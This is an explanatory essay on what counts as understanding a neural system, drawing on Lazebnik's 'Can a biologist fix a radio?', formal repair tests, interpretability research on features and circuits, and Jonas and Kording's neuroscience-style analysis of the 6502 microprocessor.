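# What counts as understanding a neural system: the radio essay, Marr's levels, training recipes and compression

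## How can a system be completely known and still not be understood?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, chooses the weights by adjusting them over many examples until most of the outputs are right. Networks trained this way recognise images, play board games and write software, and the largest have trillions of weights.

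Anyone who has a copy of a network can read every weight, record every number it computes between photograph and label, remove any part, and run the same photograph through again. This doesn't tell them how the network recognises a cat. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to grasp how it does this.

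Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that the phrase "black box" combines two complaints, that nobody can look inside and that nobody has finished understanding what they see there. The first applies only to people who use a model over the internet without access to its weights, while the second applies to everyone. Biologists have faced the second problem for longer. They have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since the 1980s, and they still argue about what it does and why. The difficulty is common to all neural systems, including brains, parts of brains and artificial networks. It has become a practical worry with artificial networks, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that every leading AI company now has a team working to find out what its own models are doing.

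### A network small enough to follow by hand

A network consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from several others and outputs a single number, as Feucht and Bau (2024) explain in *Neuron Interpretation*. That number is the unit's activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, then adds up the results and a constant, which also counts as a weight. In many networks, the unit then replaces a negative sum with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

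Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Its output should be 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. The middle layer has two units, P and Q. P computes A + B. Q computes A + B − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output unit computes P − 2Q.

| A | B | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
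| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that training is still under way and *w*, the weight from Q to the output, is −1 instead of −2. With both inputs on, the output is 2 − 1 = 1, but it should be 0. The objective, or loss function, is the quantity that training is meant to lower, and here it can be the square of the error. The loss for this input is then (2 + *w*)², which at *w* = −1 has a value of 1 and a slope of 2. Gradient descent, the usual learning rule, moves the weight a little way against the slope. If one gradient step is a tenth of the slope, the weight goes from −1 to −1.2, the output falls to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.64. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after ten steps the output is about 0.11. In real training, a computer calculates the slope for every weight, changes all the weights together, and repeats this over a huge number of examples.

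The training recipe consists of the architecture (the pattern of units and connections), the objective and the learning rule. People choose the recipe and the training data, but not the individual weights, which follow from those choices.

This small network is easy to understand. P counts the inputs that are on, Q responds only when both are on, and the output unit uses Q to cancel the count of two. The list of weights doesn't include this explanation, so a person has to work it out. A network that recognises cats uses the same arithmetic, but nobody has found a similar explanation for it.

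### Five things people mean by understanding

People who claim to understand a system may mean that they can predict what it will do, control or repair it, build another, explain why it behaves as it does, or pass that explanation on to somebody else. All five are possible for the three-unit network, but for other systems people can do only some of them.

Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, borrows the example of a perfect oracle, which gives only predictions, from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. They hold that it would not count as a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how its predictions came about. Relying on predictions that nobody understands can be dangerous. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* recounts how a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used machine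 learning to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the others could be treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of them was to send home patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the records had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, which they would have lost under the rule. The networks had learned from the same sort of records, and nobody could tell by inspecting the networks whether they contained the same rule.

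Control without explanation is common in medicine. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain's reward network, a group of regions involved in motivation and pleasure, to treat severe depression and addiction. Yet *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) notes that nobody knows what functions those regions compute. Control can even be based on a false explanation. Chirimuuta reports that for nearly three decades, researchers decoded activity in the motor cortex with a program that assumed that a neuron's firing had a simple cosine relation to the intended direction of movement, and that the neurons' preferred directions were evenly spread. Researchers now think both assumptions are false. The program still worked when it steered a device in real time, partly because the brain compensated for the second error.

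AI engineers usually build systems without explaining how they work. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the companies that build the largest models, compares the work to growing a plant. The grower sets the conditions but cannot foresee the exact structure that results.

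Being able to explain a system does not guarantee being able to predict it. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. The rule explains every change, but the only obvious way to learn whether a given cell will be on after a million steps is to compute the steps. A commenter on *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper about image-recognition networks, asked what an interpretability tool for such a game would look like. The reply was that trained networks differ from the game because they learn from a world full of repeated structure, such as trees and cars. This is a good reason to look for simple explanations of networks, but it does not show that every network has one.

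Go players have long tried to explain their skill in books, with little success. Anyone can transfer a neural network's whole skill by copying its weights exactly, but the copy comes with no explanation of how the skill works.

Engineers can copy an image network, retrain it, and find out its answer to any photograph by running it. But they can't explain why it gives that answer, or predict without running it what it will do in situations nobody has tried. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, says that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models behave as they do.

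### Prediction without simulation

In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) imagined that neuroscientists could measure every connection in a circuit, the activity of every cell and every change during learning, and asked how they would get understanding from the data. Researchers who study artificial networks are already in this position. They know the connections, the activity of each unit, the learning rule and the whole history of training examples, and they can run almost any experiment. Gao and Ganguli judged that the field still lacked a meaningful understanding of these networks, and that nobody had a suitable benchmark for such an understanding.

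Gao and Ganguli take their benchmark for understanding from physics. Richard Feynman held that people understand an equation when they can say something about its solutions without solving it. Physicists, for example, can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow without solving the Navier-Stokes equations that govern its motion each time. By this measure, even a perfect simulation of a brain, down to the ion channels in its cells, would not amount to understanding if running it were the only way to predict behaviour. Gao and Ganguli ask instead for simple coarse-grained models, which leave out most of the detail but still predict the salient aspects of behaviour. A hierarchy of such models, from rough to fine, would be better still, because moving between its levels would show which details matter for a given behaviour.

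A model of neural activity can be simple because the experiment was simple, however, rather than because the brain region works simply. When experimenters record hundreds of neurons while an animal repeats a task, a much smaller number of combined variables usually captures most of the variation. Gao and Ganguli derived an upper limit on the number of such variables that depends on how varied the task is and how smoothly neural activity changes across it, regardless of the number of neurons. Recordings from monkeys that reached in eight directions supported this. The experiment had limited the number of variables, so recording more neurons during the same task would not have revealed more.

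More than one good model may also fit the same behavior. In the small network, P could instead compute A − B and Q compute B − A, with both replacing negative results with zero and the output unit adding them. The network would give the same four answers through a different computation. Gao and Ganguli think that researchers understand a system more deeply when they study the whole space of systems that would do the same job and ask what all of them share. Aspects that vary among them may be accidents of learning.

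### Repair as a formal test

Gurushankar and Grover find this standard too vague to quantify. They propose a replacement based on the idea that whoever understands a system can fix it. Under their standard, an explanation must be short and show where to intervene.

They model a neural system as a finite set of nodes joined by one-way connections. At each time step, every node computes a function of the values that reach it. An intervention changes the function at one node at one time step. An agent who claims to have reverse-engineered the system may study its complete description, and must then produce a program of at most *M* bits. Given a desired behaviour from an agreed collection, the program must return the smallest set of interventions that produces it, or report that no set of *L* or fewer interventions does. The program may test up to *Q* sets of interventions on the system before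 it answers. The length limit rules out a table of every possible change and its effect. Because the set must be the smallest, the agent cannot swap the whole system for another.

Suppose someone wants both versions of the small network to also output 1 when both inputs are on. In the first version, they can do this by changing only the output unit, setting Q's output weight to −1. In the second version, the output unit receives two zeros both when the inputs are off and when they are on, so no change to that unit can separate the two cases. The change has to be made in the middle layer, for instance by making P ignore B. A person who could predict every output of both networks, but knew nothing else about them, could not tell which change to make.

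Some larger systems pass the test. One of Gurushankar and Grover's examples is a square grid with *N* nodes on each side, in which a message travels along the diagonal. To make the message come out at row *i* and column *j*, the program returns the nodes that link that point to the diagonal. The program needs to store only two coordinates and a simple rule, so its length grows with the logarithm of *N*, while the number of nodes grows with *N*².

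But no method works for every system. If nodes can hold infinitely many different values and compute any computable function, the systems are as powerful as general-purpose computers. Rice's theorem (1953) then applies, so no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A universal reverse engineer could decide this, because it would prescribe zero interventions whenever the system already behaved as desired. Gurushankar and Grover prove the result for *Q* = 0, with no limit on the program's length. If each node can hold only finitely many values, the problem becomes decidable. Networks on real computers belong in this second class because their numbers have finite precision, so the obstacle is their size.

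Requiring the fewest interventions makes sense in surgery, where each site may mean another operation. Gurushankar and Grover admit they see no natural reason for this requirement in artificial networks, where engineers can edit many weights as easily as one. They also require a short description that captures how the system works, which does not depend on minimizing interventions.

### Features, circuits and a current dispute

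Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network by the computations inside it. They want to find, for large networks, the kind of sentence that explained P and Q. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for such explanations in the connections between neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In an image network Amodei describes, a car detector uses wheel detectors that respond to the area below the car. When a language model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and the "Texas" and "capital" features together activate "Austin".

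Single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* cites a well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to separate the features. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in one of its models, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more.

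In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. The paper's working hypothesis is that most neurons are legible as they stand. In preliminary checks of one language model, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job. On this account, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other researchers doubt how widely this holds. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings is understood, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

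The two figures measure different things, and both could be roughly right. Labelling each neuron does not explain how the neurons work together, and there are a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model must keep for each token, roughly a word, to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent to 21.5 per cent as models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Legible neurons would make an explanation much easier to find, but someone would still have to work out how they combine to recognise a cat.

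Four views of understanding differ on what is missing when a neural system is fully open to inspection. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik, in a 2002 essay about whether a biologist could fix a radio, tied understanding to the ability to repair the system. David Marr, who studied vision, wanted explanations at three levels: the problem a system solves, the steps it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Lillicrap and Kording hold that, at least for now, people understand a network best through the architecture, objective and learning rule that produced it. The fourth view is that understanding a system means having a short description that still predicts what it does.

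## Could a biologist fix a radio, and would that show understanding?

Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the orderly process by which a cell kills itself. When he became an assistant professor, biologists were discovering new components of the process almost every week, and he feared they would finish before he had set up a laboratory. A more experienced colleague, David Papermaster, told him not to worry, because every field he had watched had followed the same pattern. A few scientists discuss an obscure question at leisure. Then a discovery suggests that the answer might lead to a miracle drug, many more researchers join the field, and for a while the models seem to explain everything. Later the predictions turn out wrong and most of the drugs fail, but researchers keep publishing papers, many of which contradict one another.

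Apoptosis research reached that stage too. Lazebnik wrote in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) that researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers on apoptosis every year, and that some 60,000 studies of cell death had come out in a decade. Biologists had published more than 23,000 papers on a single protein, the tumour suppressor p53, yet its function seemed only more mysterious. He wrote that "the more facts we learn the less we understand the process we study". Because this happened in so many fields, he suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems.

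The counts measure effort, and nobody had measured understanding. A field can also feel more confusing because its members have given up a simple but wrong model, which is a kind of progress. But Lazebnik had a way to examine the methods.

### How biologists would study a radio

Lazebnik's high school mathematics teacher used to recommend testing a method on a problem with a known solution, so Lazebnik chose a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred parts, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway, the chain of reactions through which a cell responds to a signal. He imagined biologists who knew only that the box was supposed to play music.

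Biologists would start by raising money to buy many identical working radios. They would open the radios, sort the parts by shape, colour and size, and test whether changing a part's colour affects the sound. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and look for the damage in those that stopped working. A lucky researcher finds a wire without which there is no music. The wire leads to a long extendable metal object, which the researcher names the Most Important Component. A graduate student elsewhere then finds a graphite object that the radio needs, shows that the radio can play without the metal one, and names the graphite object the Really Important Component. The two camps argue, because some radios need the metal object and other, apparently identical radios need the graphite one. Finally somebody finds a switch that determines which object a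 radio needs, and names the switch the Undoubtedly Most Important Component.

An engineer would probably recognise two aerials for different wavebands and the switch that selects the band. None of the experiments in the story gave a false result. The quarrel arose because removing a part shows only whether the radio needs it under the test conditions, not what it does. Hoffmann (2026), in *Numeracy 2.0*, finds the same gap in current biology. Suppose a gene stops responding to a stimulus when biologists delete a transcription factor, a protein that controls gene activity. They now know that the response requires the factor, but they don't know how much of the response it produces, because it may only permit a change that something else drives.

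Lazebnik's biologists end up with a catalogue of the radio's parts, a map of the connections and a record of what happens when they remove each part. This is sometimes enough to repair a radio. If a part that is red in working radios is black in the broken one and smells of burnt paint, they can replace it with a red one. Lazebnik thought that successes of this kind explain why drug companies always ask for a "target", a single molecule to blame for a disease. But radios and cells also contain parts that have to be adjusted. When several of these are out of tune, the catalogue doesn't help because the parts look normal and are connected normally.

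### A fault that no parts list shows

Lazebnik gave no figures for this, but the circuit that selects a station is simple enough to calculate. A coil and a capacitor, joined together, respond most strongly to one frequency:

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

L is the coil's inductance and C is the capacitor's capacitance. The table gives the frequency for several pairs of values.

| Coil (microhenries) | Capacitor (picofarads) | Frequency (kHz) |
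|---|---|---|
| 200 | 130 | 987 |
| 200 | 143 | 941 |
| 220 | 143 | 897 |
| 220 | 130 | 941 |
| 182 | 143 | 987 |

The first row shows a working radio tuned to a station at 987 kHz. In the second, the capacitance has risen by 10 per cent. Medium-wave stations are 9 or 10 kHz apart, so the radio is now tuned about five channels away. It no longer receives the station, although no part is missing or looks wrong.

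If only one part were faulty, the biologists could still fix the radio by swapping in parts from a working one until the station came back. In the third row, the coil has drifted by 10 per cent as well. Replacing either the capacitor or the coil alone raises the frequency to 941 kHz, which doesn't restore the station, so a biologist who tests one part at a time would conclude that neither was faulty.

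Measuring the parts isn't enough either without the formula. The frequency depends only on the product of L and C, so the capacitor that ruined reception in the second row works perfectly in the radio in the last row. Trying every combination is impractical, because ten adjustable parts with ten settings each allow ten billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to test at one a second. Lazebnik compared the biologists' chances to those of a monkey typing a Burns poem. Someone who knows the formula can measure the coil and calculate the capacitor it needs.

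### Lazebnik's diagnosis

A trained repairman could almost certainly fix the radio, and Lazebnik thought the difference between him and a biologist lay in the language they use. Biologists draw diagrams with a favourite protein in the middle and two-way arrows to everything else. They write that a balance between two groups of proteins "appears to control" whether a cell survives, which is too vague to give a clear prediction. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules, so all engineers read it the same way and can spot a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. It also omits a capacitor's colour but gives its capacitance, which engineers can use in calculations.

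Biologists had several reasons for doing without such a language. One was that cells are too complex. Lazebnik replied that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one, and that complexity is partly subjective, since the inside of a radio overwhelms a biologist but not an engineer. Another reason was that cells are too special. Lazebnik pointed out that scientists had once assumed only a vital force in living things could produce organic chemicals, and were shocked two centuries ago when a chemist made urea from inorganic materials.

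Lazebnik answered the third excuse, that biologists know too little, by pointing out that biochemists had never waited for complete knowledge. They calculated how fast a process should run, measured it, and took any discrepancy as a sign of a missing step, which could lead them to a new enzyme. A formal description would likewise help biologists see what to measure. Some colleagues asked him in private why they should bother when they could make a living from experiments alone. He warned them that formal methods might arrive as suddenly as PowerPoint did when it replaced slides.

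His replies make a stronger case that the old methods were inadequate than that engineers' methods would work. He pointed out that engineers can design and test a whole aircraft on a computer. But engineers choose designs they can analyse. Schultz (2023), who trained as an electrical engineer before turning to microbiology, notes in *mSphere of Influence* that engineered circuits have neat functional modules, whereas the parts of biological systems interact across module boundaries in ways that are hard to see.

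### Language or knowledge of the design?

The imagined repairman has two advantages over the biologists. He can read circuit diagrams, and he already knows how radios work. Lazebnik credited the first, but one of his captions hints at the second. He wrote that his radio was still broken partly because he had lost its circuit diagram.

Schultz describes an experiment that comes close to separating the two. The engineers Jon Bird and Paul Layzell built hardware that evolved its own circuits by varying the connections between components, testing each circuit and keeping the better ones. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a signal at a steady frequency, and they ruled out capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing. Half of the runs came within 1 per cent of the target frequency. The resulting circuits looked like no known oscillator, and simulations of them did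 not oscillate, even when they included the stray capacitance inside the components. The real circuits stopped oscillating if somebody unplugged the oscilloscope or a nearby soldering iron.

Bird and Layzell had the whole language of electronics and complete access to the circuit, but they still resorted to unplugging things at random, much like Lazebnik's biologists. They eventually realised that they had evolved a radio, which was picking up a signal from a nearby computer and using a long track on the circuit board as its aerial. Once they knew this, they quickly found all its parts.

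This is only one case, but it counts against the simple form of Lazebnik's diagnosis. The engineers needed an idea of what the circuit was doing before their language was much use. General knowledge of radios was enough to supply that idea, provided they thought to apply it, even though the circuit had no designer's blueprint. Artificial neural networks are more like the evolved circuit than the radio from Russia, because nobody plans how their parts will work together.

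### Is repair a good test of understanding?

People can repair things they don't understand, for example by replacing a burnt part. Even fixing a mistuned radio does not strictly require knowledge of resonance. If reception improves a little as the circuit approaches the right frequency, a machine could turn each adjusting screw slightly, keep the changes that help and repeat until the station is clear. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in much the same way, so engineers can often correct a network's behaviour by training it further, without finding out what was wrong.

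Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, defends this kind of success. He argues that programmers write new apps without a deep knowledge of the phone's electronics, and that biologists can now similarly edit genomes with only a rough understanding of the organism. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can rely on interfaces that other people designed and documented, and nobody has done this for the genome. Kamoun himself says that gene editors must compare related organisms before they can make educated guesses about what to change.

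His smartphone example also shows what a perfect repairer could miss. He imagines aliens who measure every signal in a phone and model it completely, but still cannot explain why the keys spell QWERTY. The layout survives from early typewriters, and modern phones have no particular need for it. One alien works this out by comparing phones with QWERTY and AZERTY keyboards and then coming across old typewriters in a London antique shop. The others could have repaired any phone, but no amount of work on a single phone would have taught them the layout's history.

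Someone can also understand a system without being able to repair it. An engineer may know exactly which part has failed in an old radio but be unable to buy a new one, and astronomers can explain why a star collapses but cannot prevent it. A fairer test would require someone to name the right repair, whether or not anybody can carry it out. Gurushankar and Grover's formal test does this, and it also limits the number of trials, which rules out a blind search. Someone who knows the formula for the tuned circuit would do well on such a test, because the formula gives the right capacitance for any station, including ones nobody has asked for yet. With a 200-microhenry coil, for example, a station at 1,100 kHz needs about 105 picofarads.

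A harder problem is deciding when a system is broken. A radio's maker intended it to play music, but Schultz observes that the function of a biological system is not always well defined. Apoptosis is a good example, because a cell that destroys itself may be doing what the body needs, and one that fails to do so may contribute to a cancer. Connections between signalling pathways, known as crosstalk, raise the same difficulty. In *Molecular Systems Biology at 20* (Bheda, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a collection of retrospectives, Lee Bardwell suggests that much crosstalk is proper communication in certain tissues at certain times, that some is harmless noise, and that either can become harmful in disease. A biologist therefore can't tell from the wiring alone whether a connection should be removed.

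Bird and Layzell's circuit shows that whether a system counts as broken can depend on how we describe it. With no computer nearby, the circuit failed as an oscillator but was still a working radio with nothing to receive. Repair therefore needs a standard of correct behaviour from outside the system, and for an artificial network, the people who build or use it have to supply that standard.

### What became of the formal language

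Lazebnik hoped that biology students would soon be required to learn a flexible, quantitative language, as engineering students are. Part of this has happened. The Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML) is a computer-readable format for models of biological processes. An SBML model lists the molecules, the reactions between them and the numbers that govern those reactions. SBML is the de facto standard for sharing such models, according to *SBML Level 3*, a paper by people who helped develop it. Michael (2025), in *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?*, also links Lazebnik's call to the rise of ontologies, which are agreed vocabularies that let researchers combine data from different species.

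A common language has not made the models dependable. In *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021) tested 455 published models and counted one as reproducible if different software could regenerate at least one main figure from the original paper. They reproduced 233 from the published description alone, and another 53 after correcting slips, such as a misplaced decimal point, or getting help from the original authors. They could not reproduce the remaining 169, often because the paper left out the value of a parameter or a starting concentration, much like a circuit diagram that omits a capacitor's value. Even among the 66 models that their authors had submitted in SBML, the standard format, 29 could not reproduce the published results directly.

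Part of the trouble is that SBML describes a model without recording what the researchers did with it. A companion language, SED-ML, specifies the simulation to run. In *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository*, Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues (2025) examined a public library of models that curators had checked by hand, and found that almost all its existing SED-ML files contained errors that stopped them from running. After extensive corrections, 932 of 1,055 models gave the same results in at least two simulation programs. This is good evidence that the programs solve the equations correctly, but Smith and colleagues did not set out to test whether the equations describe the cell.

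Even a model that fits the data may leave its parameters uncertain. Biologists often find that many parameters can vary widely while the model's behaviour stays much the same, as L and C can in the tuned circuit if their product is fixed. *Systems biology during 20 years of PLoS Computational Biology* (Alber, Birtwistle and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still debate how much this matters. The product is enough to predict which station the radio will receive, but someone who wants to replace the coil needs the value of L.

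Outside systems biology, the field that builds these models, few biologists use the language. Hoffmann writes that experimental studies in biomedicine rarely describe a regulatory mechanism quantitatively, and that journals can send a paper to specialist reviewers if it contains even the smallest equation. Statistics, by contrast, became routine once journals and funders demanded it. Most biologists have still not adopted the language after 24 years, though Lazebnik thought the change might be as quick as the move to PowerPoint.

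The medical results have been modest too. *A Roadmap for the Future of Systems Biology in Cancer Research* (2025) says the field's promise to explain how molecular changes alter the course of cancer "remains incompletely fulfilled". In *Systems biology in the era of AI*, Helmy and Selvarajoo (2026) blame the slow work of building models that track concentrations over time, which need many parameters and data that are scarce. They ask whether the field is entering a "winter" as attention moves to AI. Their main evidence is journal citation rates, however, and Alber and colleagues describe the same field as mature and influential. Helmy and Selvarajoo also think the AI models now attracting attention offer predictions with little explanation of mechanism. Interest in simulating cells is still strong. In November 2026 the Arc Institute announced the winners of its annual competition to advance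 the science of a "virtual cell" (Greenwood 2026, *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'*).

Formal models have done best on small systems. Felix Naef, another contributor to the retrospectives that Bheda and colleagues collected, describes the daily clock of a cyanobacterium, which researchers can rebuild in a test tube from three proteins, with ATP for energy. Ruedi Aebersold writes in the same collection that models of confined processes yielded insights that a list of molecules could not, but that the modelling strategies do not scale to more complex systems.

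The most ambitious attempt to go further is a simulation of an entire cell. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) modelled JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome biologists had cut down to little more than the essentials. The simulation covers how the cell metabolises, copies and uses its genes, grows and divides, in three dimensions and over a complete cell cycle. The team repeatedly checked the work against experiments and refined it, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. They did this without knowing what every gene was for. In the closely related JCVI-syn3.0, genes with no assigned function make up 17 per cent of the genome, according to *Exploring lipid diversity and minimalism to define membrane requirements for synthetic cells*. This gives some support to Lazebnik's reply to those who thought biologists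 knew too little to begin.

A simulation on this scale can predict a great deal and still be very hard to understand, so by Gao and Ganguli's standard it is a starting point for simpler models. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* already uses it as one. The paper averages 50 runs of the whole-cell model and reduces much of the cycle to a timetable, in which the cell starts to copy its DNA at 5 minutes, finishes at 50, has doubled its volume by 65 and completes its cycle at 105. In the full model, copying starts when a particular protein binds to the chromosome. The paper replaces that step with a fixed time to study how the two copies of the chromosome move apart.

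## What did studying a microprocessor with neuroscience methods show?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a computer chip. Neuroscientists usually can't check an analysis of a brain because nobody knows the right answer, but engineers know how the chip works, so anyone can check the findings. Lazebnik had only imagined biologists studying a radio. Others had described the idea of studying a computer this way as a thought experiment, including Brown (2014) in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*.

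The chip belongs to the MOS 6502 family, which powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches. A simulation based on this wiring diagram is accurate enough to run old video games, and it shows the state of every transistor and wire at every step. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

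Jonas and Kording also described what a satisfying explanation of the chip would look like. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, which contains an adder for whole bytes. That adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy, and the two researchers judged each method by how far it led towards it.

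### Lesions and the "Donkey Kong transistors"

The first analysis used the chip's wiring diagram. An algorithm that groups transistors by their connections found several "types" around three of the registers, including some that store a digital state and some that mostly invert a signal. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and no algorithm could work out what the chip computes from these groups.

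Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. The lesion made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 200 lesions stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist who found 186 brain cells like these might conclude that each was specialised for one behaviour.

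Yet the chip has no Donkey Kong transistors. The game is a program in memory, and the transistors carry out operations that any program can use. Binary addition shows how a general part can look specialised. The sum 5 + 3 is 101 + 011, and adding the two rightmost digits produces a carry. If lesioning a transistor destroys that carry, the result is 110, which is 6 instead of 8. The sum 4 + 3 needs no carry and still comes to 7. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that needed this carry before its first frame, the lesion would stop only Donkey Kong. If the experimenters then added a fourth game that also needed the carry, the transistor would no longer look specialised, although nothing on the chip had changed.

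A lesion with no effect is also hard to interpret. The test may not require what the part does, or another part may be able to do the same job, so that destroying either one alone changes nothing. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied this problem in a small network that played an arcade game. They lesioned every unit and connection, and compared damaging one element at a time with damaging several together.

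### Tuning, correlations and rhythms

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus or action. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they displayed had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed as the game moved between stages.

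"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also examined 64 transistors together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggested that the transistors switched independently, but a model that assumed independence was badly wrong about how often many of them switched at once. Brain recordings show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation. Neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but the chip produced it with very simple interactions between transistors.

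Averaging the transistor switching within each region of the chip gave signals much like those from electrodes that pick up the combined activity of many brain cells. Each region had its own rhythms, and the signals' power fell at higher frequencies, roughly as it does in brains. The chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation, whereas some neuroscientists think that such rhythms in brains coordinate communication between regions.

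### Arrows between regions

Jonas and Kording used the same regional signals to test Granger causality, a popular way to infer which brain regions influence which. The method compares two predictions of a signal Y. The first uses only Y's own past, and the second also uses the past of another signal, X:

Yₜ = Σ aᵢYₜ₋ᵢ + eₜ

Yₜ = Σ cᵢYₜ₋ᵢ + Σ bᵢXₜ₋ᵢ + uₜ

If the errors u are reliably smaller than the errors e, X "Granger-causes" Y. Jonas and Kording used 20 past time steps and a conditional version of the method, which also accounts for the other recorded regions.

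Some of the resulting arrows correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits, which record things like whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong, the method found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone without the chip's design could not have told which arrows were right.

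The word "causality" is misleading here, because the method only measures whether X helps predict Y. If a third event reaches X before it reaches Y, X's past will improve the prediction even if X does nothing to Y. Taking other regions into account helps only if the experimenters have recorded the true source. In *PLOS Science Wednesday*, a public question session (Jonas and Kording, 2017), Kording said that specialists know these methods don't show causal connections, but that every experimentalist he had talked to about them wanted to interpret the results as causal.

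### Six components and a clock

The last analysis applied non-negative matrix factorisation to all 3,510 transistors at once. This method approximates a large table of activity by combining a few underlying signals, each with its own pattern of transistors, and allows no negative numbers in the signals or the patterns. Jonas and Kording chose six components because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals known to exist in the chip. Two components closely followed the two phases of the clock, which keeps the chip's operations in step. Another followed the signal that indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

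The factorisation gave the most successful result, since it recovered real variables without labels. But it revealed nothing about the adders or the instruction cycle. The researchers also needed a list of 25 known signals to recognise what they had found, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

Jonas and Kording had complete, noise-free data and could manipulate any part of the chip, so more data would not have helped. Their findings also closely resembled published findings about brains. A brain study can therefore produce a plausible rhythm or tuning curve without bringing anyone closer to understanding the computation behind it. The experiment does not show that the methods could never work. Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked, judged success by inspection, and had no method that recovered the hierarchy to compare with the ones that failed.

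### Was the test fair?

The paper divided neuroscientists before it was published. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people at a workshop told Jonas they had thought of the experiment years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador said the paper put into words what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Others told Jonas he had only shown that he was a bad experimentalist.

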